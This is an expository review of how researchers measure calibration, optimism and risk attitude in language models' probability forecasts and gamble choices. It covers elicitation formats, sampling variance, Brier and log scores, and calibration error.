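# Measuring optimism, calibration and risk attitude in language models' forecasts and choices

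## Belief, preference and choice

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and answers questions in ordinary language. People increasingly use these models to estimate how likely something is, or to recommend a decision, when they don't yet know, for example, whether a patient has a disease or whether a project will finish on time. Researchers have begun to measure how the models handle this uncertainty by asking them for probabilities, offering them gambles, and converting the answers into numbers. Most of the results date from 2025 and 2026.

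Most of those numbers describe one of three properties. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Optimism is a tendency to expect good outcomes. Risk attitude is the willingness to give up some average payoff for more certainty, or for more risk. The first two concern beliefs, which are the probabilities an agent gives to events. The third concerns preferences, or how much the agent wants one outcome over another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, call even the definition of belief for a language model "highly nontrivial". In practice, "belief" and "preference" are shorthand for the probabilities and rankings of outcomes that would best explain a model's answers.

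### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 44%, "the" with 33%, "your" with 15% and "that" with 8%. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If it picks "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 77%.

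The model first computes a raw score z for each token, and a setting called temperature, τ, governs how the scores turn into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ), with the sum running over all tokens j.

This formula is the softmax rule. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 shifts it toward unlikely ones (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*). If the four words above were the only candidates, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "all" from 44% to 58%, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 35%. At a temperature close to zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time.

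Because of the random draw, one prompt can produce different answers, so experimenters send it repeatedly. Each request is called a run, and the model has no memory of earlier runs. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, put each choice in their stability tests to a model 50 times at temperature 1. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked each question five to ten times, at temperature 0.7 for most models and 1.0 for the rest. Some models no longer let experimenters control such settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature a user sets. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers cannot switch off that model's thinking, the reasoning text it generates before an answer.

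A model's token probabilities differ from the probabilities it states. A model that prints "70%" on every run when asked about rain states a probability of 70%, but the probability of the tokens that spell "70%" is close to 100%. Similarly, accepting a bet in 60 runs out of 100 doesn't mean that the model puts the chance of winning at 60%. When the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", the token probabilities directly give the choice frequencies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that the softmax rule is then identical to the conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice in which the better option is chosen more often, but not always. This result applies to the model's default choice, before any reasoning.

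A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, first on instructions paired with suitable responses and then on material meant to make its behaviour acceptable. A base model continues whatever text it receives, which may not produce an answer. When Cho and Koshiyama asked for probabilities in a fixed format, the base version of one Mistral model gave a readable reply about 11% of the time, and the post-trained version always did. Comparing the two versions is still the cleanest way to find out how post-training changed a model's probabilities, because they share the same architecture and original training.

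### Calibration and optimism

If a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days and it rains on 70 of them, its 70% forecasts are calibrated. If it rained on only 55, they would be overconfident. Calibration alone takes little skill, because a service that announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would also be calibrated. Scoring rules, which grade each probability against its outcome, also reward telling wet days from dry ones.

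Calling a forecast optimistic requires a judgement about which outcome is desirable. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 new restaurants a 60% chance of surviving three years, and 45 survive. The forecaster was optimistic by 15 points, at least on these questions. Asking about bad outcomes as well, such as fires and lawsuits, would help rule out another explanation. A forecaster that overrates those too tends to rate whatever the question names as likely, which psychologists call acquiescence. A study with only hopeful questions would mistake this for optimism.

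A forecaster can be well calibrated on average and still be optimistic. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to each of 100 good events and 100 bad ones, and 60 of the good events and 80 of the bad ones happen. Exactly 70% of the 200 events have happened, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it has overestimated the good events by ten percentage points and underestimated the bad ones by ten. This bias is visible only when good and bad events are scored separately. Cho and Koshiyama make a related criticism of the usual calibration metrics, which add up the size of errors and ignore their direction.

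The study of optimism as a bias in people goes back to the psychologist Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), in which 258 college students compared their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On the whole, they rated their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. A 2011 reply with the same main title showed that unbiased answers can produce this pattern for purely statistical reasons. For example, if one person in ten carries nearly all the risk of an illness, the other nine are right to call their own risk below average. *A Primer on Unrealistic Optimism* notes that researchers measure the bias in several ways, and work on language models has added more. Cho and Koshiyama, for instance, ask for the probability of the outcome itself instead of a comparison with peers.

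### Expected value, expected utility and the break-even rule

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each payoff weighted by its probability. Consider a bet that pays a gain G with probability p and costs a loss L otherwise. Its expected value is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L/(G + L).

That threshold is the break-even probability. It is 50% at even money, where G equals L, and 25% for a bet that risks 100 to win 300. An agent that accepts every bet above the threshold and declines every bet below it is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average payoff affects its choices.

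Many people don't judge bets by expected money alone, and economists usually describe the difference with a utility function, a curve that gives the worth of each amount to the agent. The agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those worths. Suppose an agent owns 100 units, values any amount at its square root, and is offered an even-money bet of 75 units. Winning would take it from 100 units to 175, and its utility from 10 to about 13.2. Losing would leave it with 25 units and a utility of 5. It stands to gain 3.2 in utility or lose 5, so its break-even probability of winning is 5/8.2, or about 61%. This agent is risk-averse, since it turns down bets that would make money on average. With a stake of only 10 units the threshold falls to about 51%, so the curve matters more when the stakes are large. A language model has no savings, so any wealth used in the calculation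 comes from the prompt's wording or the researcher's assumptions.

The square-root curve also combines two motives that Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish. Someone who prefers a small certain sum to a small chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have no use for the large sum. Mikaelson and colleagues' basic test offers a choice between a sure number of play-money tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, otherwise nothing. A model that chooses a sure 8 tokens over this gamble, which is worth 10 on average, is risk-averse in the sense most of this literature uses. The sure amount that an agent values equally with the gamble is its certainty equivalent.

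The use of hypothetical gambles and the doubts about expected utility both owe much to *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979). Kahneman and Tversky concluded from people's hypothetical choices that expected utility describes human behaviour badly, partly because people give extra weight to outcomes they regard as certain. A test that offers a choice between a sure amount and a gamble could therefore reflect this preference for certainty as well as any general dislike of risk.

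Many language-model experiments adapt the format of Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), a list of choices in which the terms improve step by step. Their subjects chose ten times between a safer lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Taking the riskier lottery means giving up $1.50 in the bad case for an extra $1.85 in the good one, so the break-even probability is 1.50/3.35, or about 45%. A risk-neutral person therefore picks the safer lottery in the first four rows and then switches. About two thirds of the subjects picked it more than four times. Multiplying hypothetical payoffs by 20 or more made little difference, but subjects became much more risk-averse when the larger payoffs were in cash. This is a problem for research on language models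 because, as Yamin and colleagues observe, it is difficult to offer them a credible incentive.

### What a declined bet leaves open

In this example, a model declines the earlier bet of 75 units at even money, which the experimenter thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. At that probability, the bet is worth 15 units on average. The table lists five agents that could have received the same offer, each owning 100 units, and uses the experimenter's 60% as the true chance of winning.

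| Agent | Chance it gives to winning | Chance it needs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, risk-neutral | 60% | 50% | accepts |
| Optimistic, risk-neutral | 70% | 50% | accepts |
| Pessimistic, risk-neutral | 45% | 50% | declines |
| Accurate, risk-averse (square-root utility) | 60% | 61% | declines |
| Optimistic, more risk-averse (logarithmic utility) | 70% | 71% | declines |

The refusal is equally consistent with the last three. One underrates the bet, one rates it correctly but dislikes the risk, and one overrates it but dislikes the risk even more. Belief and risk attitude vary independently, so knowing that a forecaster is calibrated doesn't help predict how it will bet. An optimistic agent can also be risk-neutral. If it adds ten percentage points to every chance of winning, it will accept even-money bets that really win 45% of the time and lose an average of 7.5 units on each.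 Asking the same question a hundred times measures the acceptance rate more precisely but doesn't separate belief from risk attitude.

Economists studying people have known for decades that different combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choice. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, combining two preferences (selfish, or caring equally about both players' payoffs) with three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, including two selfish proposers who expect the other player to refuse low offers.

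The same ambiguity affects medical decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's diagnoses by the weights it implicitly gives to a false alarm, a missed illness and deferring the decision. Leaving deferral aside, the break-even rule says that the model should diagnose the illness when its probability exceeds the weight on a false alarm divided by the sum of the weights on the two errors. This threshold is 50% for a model that weights both errors equally and 20% for one that treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. A positive diagnosis could therefore come from a model that puts the illness at 60%, or from one that puts it at 25% but gives more weight to missing it. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Yamin and colleagues' paper on validating beliefs gives the example of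 a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions, which may be because it is overconfident about the diagnosis or because it treats questions as a burden on the patient.

A probability alone does not determine an action, which also depends on preferences. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes training a model to report its probability but withhold a decision when the prompt does not supply the utilities.

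One solution is to state the odds, as Holt and Laury did, so that belief no longer varies. Models can at least read such odds correctly. When Cho and Koshiyama put the base rate into the question, every model they tested repeated it exactly. However, repeating a figure is weaker evidence of belief than acting on it. Few decisions outside the laboratory have stated odds.

Stated odds do not easily separate beliefs from utilities when researchers estimate both from a large set of choices. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents that choose by the softmax rule over expected utilities. Choices on uncertain events showed clearly how closely an agent followed expected utility, but barely separated its beliefs from its utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Adding gambles with known odds makes the utilities recoverable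 in principle, but with the total number of choices held equal, it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%. Helzner leaves the search for more informative gambles to future work.

The alternative is to measure the belief separately, as Manski recommends for surveys of people. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish a model that misreads risk from one that prefers it. They ask a model to rate the danger and then to make a decision, and study how the decision depends on the rating. Asking people for a belief can change the choice they make next, but this can be avoided with language models. Both papers by Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate runs, so that neither answer can influence the other. The method still assumes that a model's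 decisions reflect the probability it states.

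## Asking for a probability, and asking again

A researcher who wants to measure a model's belief separately from its decisions must first choose an answer format. If the question is whether it will rain tomorrow, the researcher can ask for a percentage, read the probability the model assigns to the token "Yes", or count how many of 100 runs answer "yes". If the question is how much rain will fall, the researcher can ask for a range. The same model can produce quite different numbers under these formats because they measure different things.

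### Stated numbers and token probabilities

Asking a model to state a number works with nearly every model that follows instructions, including models that hide their reasoning and closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the internals private. The result is the number the model prints after any reasoning. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether cancer trials would run to completion, and required each reply to end with a line giving an integer from 0 to 100. Fezzi's earlier software had taken the first number in short replies, so it misread some that began with a trial code. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) instead used a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to register a change of two or three percentage points.

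What the model writes before giving a number can also affect that number. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that asking for a range before the final probability worked slightly better than asking for the probability directly. Another variant asks the model to give every candidate answer a probability, so that the total is 100%. According to the review in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), this improved accuracy and calibration on several sets of questions, but made both worse for one small model on a set of mathematics problems.

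A model computes token probabilities before it randomly picks a token, so one request that returns them can replace many runs. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities approximate how often each answer would appear over many identical requests, as long as the first token is the answer and not the start of an introductory remark. They therefore measure how likely the model is to give an answer, which can differ from the probability it would state for the event being forecast.

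Some models split an answer such as 23 into two tokens, "2" and "3". In that case, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) multiplies the probability of the first digit by the probability of the second given the first, so if these are 30% and 40%, the answer 23 has a probability of 12%. The providers' interfaces returned only the five most likely tokens at each position. When the probabilities of the valid answers among them added up to less than 90%, the study excluded the case from any analysis that needed the whole distribution.

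Some closed models return no token probabilities. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final token depends on the reasoning in that run. Suppose the reasoning leads to "Yes" in six runs out of ten and to "No" in four, and the final word is almost certain each time. Any single run would show a probability for "Yes" near 0% or 100%, and only an average over many runs would show about 60%.

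Early comparisons of these two formats, from 2022 to 2024, did not show that either was clearly better. Fezzi summarises that work as finding that stated probabilities could outperform token probabilities in post-trained models but tended to be overconfident. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* describes a 2024 study of health questions that found token probabilities more accurate, especially for smaller models. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) tried both formats on 191 graduate-level science questions with a Llama model, and on 30 with GPT-5.2. The broad trends agreed, but token probabilities varied more and differed from the stated ones by a moderate, systematic amount. A study measuring a bias of a few points therefore shouldn't mix the two formats.

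### Repeated answers and ranges

Counting a model's answers over repeated runs requires no access to token probabilities, and it captures the variation that comes from differences in reasoning between runs. But a precise estimate takes many runs. If a model answers "yes" half the time, the standard error of the observed share (the typical size of its chance error) is 16 percentage points with 10 runs and 5 with 100. An answer that appears in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs.

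The share of runs that give an answer also tends to exaggerate the model's certainty in it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) repeatedly asked a Llama model to name one travel destination, and separately asked it to state a probability for each destination. The repeated choices fell on very few destinations, even at temperature 1, while the stated distributions covered many more. The study treats the single choices as the model's best guess and the stated distribution as its beliefs.

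Forecasters can give ranges for quantities, but not for a single yes-or-no event. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time, and researchers can check this by measuring coverage, the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. Coverage ranged from 61.5% to 79.1%, so every model's intervals were too narrow. For most models, coverage was above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when the true value was over 100,000.

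Models adjust their intervals to the confidence level they are asked for, but not by enough. GPT-5.4's intervals contained the right answer 68% of the time when the prompt left the level open and 75% when it asked for 90%. Qin and Andriushchenko tested three models at 80%, 90% and 95%. The models widened their intervals as the level rose, but their coverage fell further short of the target. The shortfall is even larger in Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), *LLMs are Overconfident*, where 99% intervals for rough estimation problems contained the right answer 65% of the time on average.

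Researchers with access to a model's internals can also estimate a range without asking for one. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained a small statistical model, called a probe, to predict the spread of a language model's numerical answers from that model's internal activations. The probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the answers the language model then gave, though those answers may all be far from the truth.

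### How much runs differ

Forecasting studies often average several runs. Lu averaged the answers to five separate requests per question. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, averaged three runs, and differences between them accounted for about 4% of the total variance. In Fezzi's study, the median standard deviation across runs was about two percentage points.

An agent that searches the web has more ways to vary between runs, since each run may find different evidence. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) built one that follows a fixed procedure. It starts with a base probability p, taken from a statistical model where one applies, and converts it to odds, p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence that the base probability leaves out. In one example, the chance that Apple's shares would close above $300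 started at 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. Multiplying by factors of 0.85, 0.78 and 1.12 lowered the odds to 0.229, a probability of 18.6%.

Cao and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the forecasts for each question averaged 4.1 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4-mini, and it was below ten points on at least 94% of questions. The fixed procedure may explain some of this stability. On stock-price questions, for instance, about 92% of GPT-5.4's forecasts used the same type of statistical model.

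Verdicts can be less stable than probabilities. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents data sets containing 700 months of simulated stock returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent built a forecasting model and judged whether it would beat the historical average. On 40 of the data sets, every agent did the task three times. Two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. Differences between runs made up 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance of a single decision, respectively. In the main experiments, these three agents reported success exactly when they put its probability at 50% or more. This cut-off probably contributes to the disagreement, because a move from 48% to 52% was enough to reverse the conclusion.

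### More runs or more questions

Suppose a researcher wants a model's mean tilt, the average number of percentage points by which its probabilities exceed some reference, such as known base rates. The tilt varies between questions, with standard deviation σ_b, and between runs of the same question, with standard deviation σ_r. Averaging k runs divides the run variance by k but leaves the variance between questions alone. Averaging over n independent questions then divides everything by n. The standard error of the mean tilt is

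SE = √[(σ_b² + σ_r²/k) / n].

If the standard deviation is 8 points between questions and 4 between runs (close to the figure for Cao and colleagues' agent), 60 questions with 10 runs each give a standard error of √[(64 + 1.6)/60], or 1.05 points. Increasing to 100 runs each only reduces it to 1.03.

| Questions | Runs per question | Total requests | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 1.15 |
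| 60 | 10 | 600 | 1.05 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 1.03 |
| 240 | 10 | 2,400 | 0.52 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.37 |

Even unlimited runs on 60 questions would reduce the error only to 1.03, while 600 requests spread over 600 questions reduce it to 0.37. A researcher who treats 10 runs on each of 60 questions as 600 independent answers will also calculate 0.37, which is about a third of the correct value. Anthropic recommends averaging the runs within each question and treating each average as one data point, which avoids this mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that with fewer than a few hundred questions, the usual normal-curve intervals tend to understate uncertainty, often dramatically. Doubling the 1.05 to get a 95% interval would therefore be risky.

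*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both sources of variance with 16 models and 99 programming problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The study used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it, and repeats could narrow the interval more at higher temperatures.

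These results assume that the questions are a sample from a larger population. If the researcher only cares about the 60 questions in the set, the variance between them no longer counts as error. The standard error is then 4/√600, or 0.16 points, with 10 runs per question and 0.05 points with 100, so more runs do reduce it.

Repeated runs also help when comparing two models on the same questions, because subtracting one model's answer from the other's cancels any effect a question has on both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in these paired comparisons the variation from runs typically exceeds the variation from questions. Suppose the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, and each model's answers have a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. With 60 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the standard error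 of the mean difference from 0.77 to 0.35.

### Errors that every run shares

Suppose the true chance of an event is 65% and a model's answers scatter around 75%. Averaging more runs tends to bring the estimate closer to 75% rather than 65%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a short proof. If every run has the same expected error b on a question, the expected error of the average of N runs is (b + b + … + b)/N, which is still b.

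Runs of a model can be independent draws and still make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows this for rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the data set, because both runs shared the model's error on each question. For runs of different models, the correlation was 0.37 to 0.60. After the model's average error on each question was subtracted, the errors of two runs of the same model were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03).

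A panel of similar models can therefore look more reliable than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging still cuts their random noise to 29% of one member's, so the panel's answers are steadier but almost as biased. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation must come from the outcomes, because when an unlikely event happens, even good forecasters with nothing else in common err in the same direction.

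### Faults in repeated measurements

Each repeated run should start in a new session. In a continuing conversation, the model's previous answers are part of the prompt, so a first answer of 70% can pull the next one towards 70%. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to use separate sessions through a programming interface, since chat websites may add stored memories or custom instructions. Lin also warns about research software that saves a reply and returns it when the researcher sends the same prompt again. Identical answers produced this way are not evidence that the model is consistent.

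An answer of 50% can be an estimate that the event is as likely as not, a default in the absence of any information, or a way of avoiding the question. When Cao and colleagues let an agent choose how to combine evidence, it almost always started from 50% without giving a reason. Some models decline openly, as two DeepSeek models did in Lu's study on nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan. Researchers should count such refusals separately, because recording them as 50% can distort the result. If 5% of answers are refusals and the events in question have a base rate of 10%, each refusal adds 40 points and the mean tilt rises by two points, nearly twice the standard error in the example with 60 questions and 10 runs.

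Providers can also change a model while keeping its name. Between Fezzi's two rounds of data collection, Google began to answer requests for one Gemini model with a newer version. The chance that the model's forecasts ranked a completed trial above a stopped one rose from about 82% to 87%. Liu could access the two GPT-6.1 models only under undated names, and so repeated the original condition alongside a new one to check for changes. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that a larger sample isn't necessarily more reliable when a model's output distribution changes during sampling.

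Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Computers round the results of long calculations, and the rounding can differ slightly between requests. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that changes the text that follows. Lin lists rounding as one cause, along with changes in the provider's equipment and unannounced updates. The setting may also have no effect on some models, which could be why about a fifth of the forecasts from a DeepSeek model in Fezzi's study jumped between 0 and 100 at a requested temperature of zero. Even when the setting works, it only makes one answer repeatable, and that answer may not be typical of the model's answers.

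### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Lin distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings. Parameter and version stability is consistency across technical settings, such as temperature, and across model updates. Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts with the same meaning but different wording. A model that answered 70% on every run of one prompt and 60% on every run of a reworded version would have perfect test-retest reliability but poor parallel-forms reliability. Lin suggests varying the question's phrasing, the order of the options, the punctuation and the labels, such as "(A), (B)" or "1., 2.". Mikaelson and colleagues also include prompt variations in their gamble benchmark.

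Larger changes in presentation can greatly affect accuracy. Lu gave models the same news articles but asked them to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day of its outcome. For OpenAI's o3, this worsened the Brier score (the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes) from 0.135 to 0.199.

Two prompts are parallel forms only if they give the model the same information. In one sentence added to the agents' instructions, Liu told them either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that prediction was very unlikely to work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported success in 61% of data sets with the encouraging sentence and 32% with the discouraging one. Some change is reasonable because the added sentence is a claim about the evidence, but the same change in response to new punctuation would be a fault in the measurement.

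A single wording may shift a model's answers by the same amount on every question, and neither more runs nor more questions would remove that error. Suppose the shift varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 60 questions and 10 runs, the standard error then rises from 1.05 to about 3.2 points, and it stays at about 3.2 even with 100 runs. Asking each question once in each of ten wordings would take the same 600 requests and lower the standard error to about 1.4 points.

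## Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Researchers can grade a forecast only once they know the outcome. Even then, a single forecast is rarely right or wrong, since an event with a true chance of 70% still fails to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

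Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 events, and 60 of them happen. Each event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and each one that doesn't scores 0.8², or 0.64. The average is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. Assigning 60% to every event would have scored 0.24. Even assigning 50% to every event, which gives no information about which outcome is more likely, would have scored 0.25.

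The log score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave an event probability p, the penalty is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. In the same example, the average penalty is 0.78 for saying 80% and 0.67 for saying 60%.

Both scores reward honest reporting. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, its expected Brier score is

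q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the squared term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q, so any other answer, bolder or more cautious, makes the expected score worse. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) calls a scoring rule with this property proper, and includes the Brier and log scores among its examples. The plain distance between p and o is not proper. A forecaster who believes 60% expects a distance of 0.48 from saying 60% but only 0.40 from saying 100%, so exaggerating improves the expected score.

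A proper scoring rule gives a language model an incentive to report its actual probabilities only if developers use the score in training. In an evaluation, the rule's advantage is that models don't rank higher for exaggerating or hedging.

The Brier score and the log penalty differ most on confident mistakes. A forecast of 99% for an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, and a log penalty of 4.6. For a forecast of 100%, the log penalty is infinite. In Fezzi's study of cancer trials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, so one miss among those answers would have made its average log penalty infinite. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 it would have received by always giving the share of trials that ran to completion.

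### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

To draw a reliability diagram, the researcher groups forecasts with similar probabilities and plots each group's average probability against the share of its events that happened. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group.

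A forecaster might give an 80% chance to 100 events, of which 60 happen, and a 20% chance to another 100, of which 20 happen. The first group's forecasts are 20 points too high and the second group's match the observed frequency, so the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is 0.22, the average of 0.28 for the first group and 0.16 for the second.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. If group k contains n(k) of the N forecasts, all with probability p(k), and a share f(k) of its events happen, while f is the share over all questions, then

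Brier = Σ (n(k)/N)(p(k) − f(k))² − Σ (n(k)/N)(f(k) − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, or how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and better discrimination lowers the score. The last term depends only on the questions, and is largest when half the events happen. In the example, 40% of the events happened, so the last term is 0.24. The first two are 0.02 and 0.04, and 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 gives the same score as before, 0.22.

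A forecaster that said 40% on all 200 questions would have only one group, with p(k), f(k) and f all equal to 40%. Its miscalibration and discrimination would both be zero, and it would score 0.24. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and it would score worse than the forecaster whose ECE was 0.10.

The last term also makes Brier scores from different question sets hard to compare. If only 10% of the events happen, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09, which looks much better than 0.22 but takes no skill. The Brier skill score can correct for this by measuring the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on the score from always stating the base rate. It is about 8% for the forecaster who scored 0.22.

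Forecasts can also distinguish likely from unlikely successes when they are very poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry and analysis. Its average estimate on the 87 valid problems was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, while a constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09. Yet it solved three of the eight problems it had rated at 80–89%, and only two of the 42 it had rated at 50–59%. A randomly chosen solved problem had a 71% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one. This measure of discrimination is called AUC, and guessing gives 50%. The ratings would therefore help in deciding which problems to try first.

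### Why calibration error cannot show a lean

ECE ignores the direction of errors. Suppose a second forecaster gives 40% instead of 80% on the first 100 questions, and 20% on the rest. It is also 20 points off in one group and right in the other, so its ECE is 0.10 and its Brier score is again 0.22. But its average probability is 30%, ten points below the share of events that happened, while the original forecaster's average of 50% is ten points above. If the events were desirable, the second forecaster would be a pessimist and the original an optimist.

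The average of p − o keeps the sign of each error, so it shows whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, but it can hide overconfidence. For example, a forecaster might give 90% to events that happen 80% of the time and, equally often, 10% to events that happen 20% of the time. Its average error is zero, although its probabilities are too extreme at both ends. To detect this, researchers convert each forecast into confidence in the favoured answer, so that a 10% chance of "yes" becomes 90% confidence in "no". They then compare average confidence with the share of correct answers.

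ECE can also be compared with the average error, since the two are equal in size only if every group errs in the same direction. In Fezzi's study, 75.4% of the trials ran to completion and Claude Opus 5.5's average forecast was 65.8%, which is 9.6 points too low. Its ECE was the same size, 0.096, so its forecasts were too low, or at best exact, at every level of probability. DeepSeek's average forecast was 8.1 points too low but its ECE was 0.219, because it erred in both directions and much of the error cancelled out in the average.

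Chance alone produces some expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE uses absolute values, which keep random deviations from cancelling. With 300 questions spread evenly over ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 on average. ECE also depends on how many groups the researcher chooses.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, such as expecting 80 correct answers on a test and getting 60. Overplacement is overrating one's rank, as when an average driver claims to be among the best. Overprecision is excessive certainty about the truth, and people often show it by giving ranges that are too narrow. These errors can occur separately. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) gives the example of a student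 who is too certain but underestimates her performance, because she is convinced she has failed an exam that she passed.

In most tests, language models estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. Michael and colleagues point out that these estimates can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overrating one's chance of being right. The overly narrow intervals in Qin and Andriushchenko's study are more direct evidence of overprecision.

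Overplacement is harder to test because a model has no obvious peers. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had models answer questions and estimate their confidence in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and compared their overconfidence in these roles with their overconfidence when they had no role. The result depends partly on how a model plays a layman, which may differ from how it would rank itself against one.

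Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) found that, in people, the three kinds share a common core and that individual differences in it are stable over time. Whether the same holds for models is unknown. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes an experiment in which people and four models predicted how well they would do at trivia, at forecasting football games and Academy Awards, and at a drawing game. Both groups tended to overestimate their performance.

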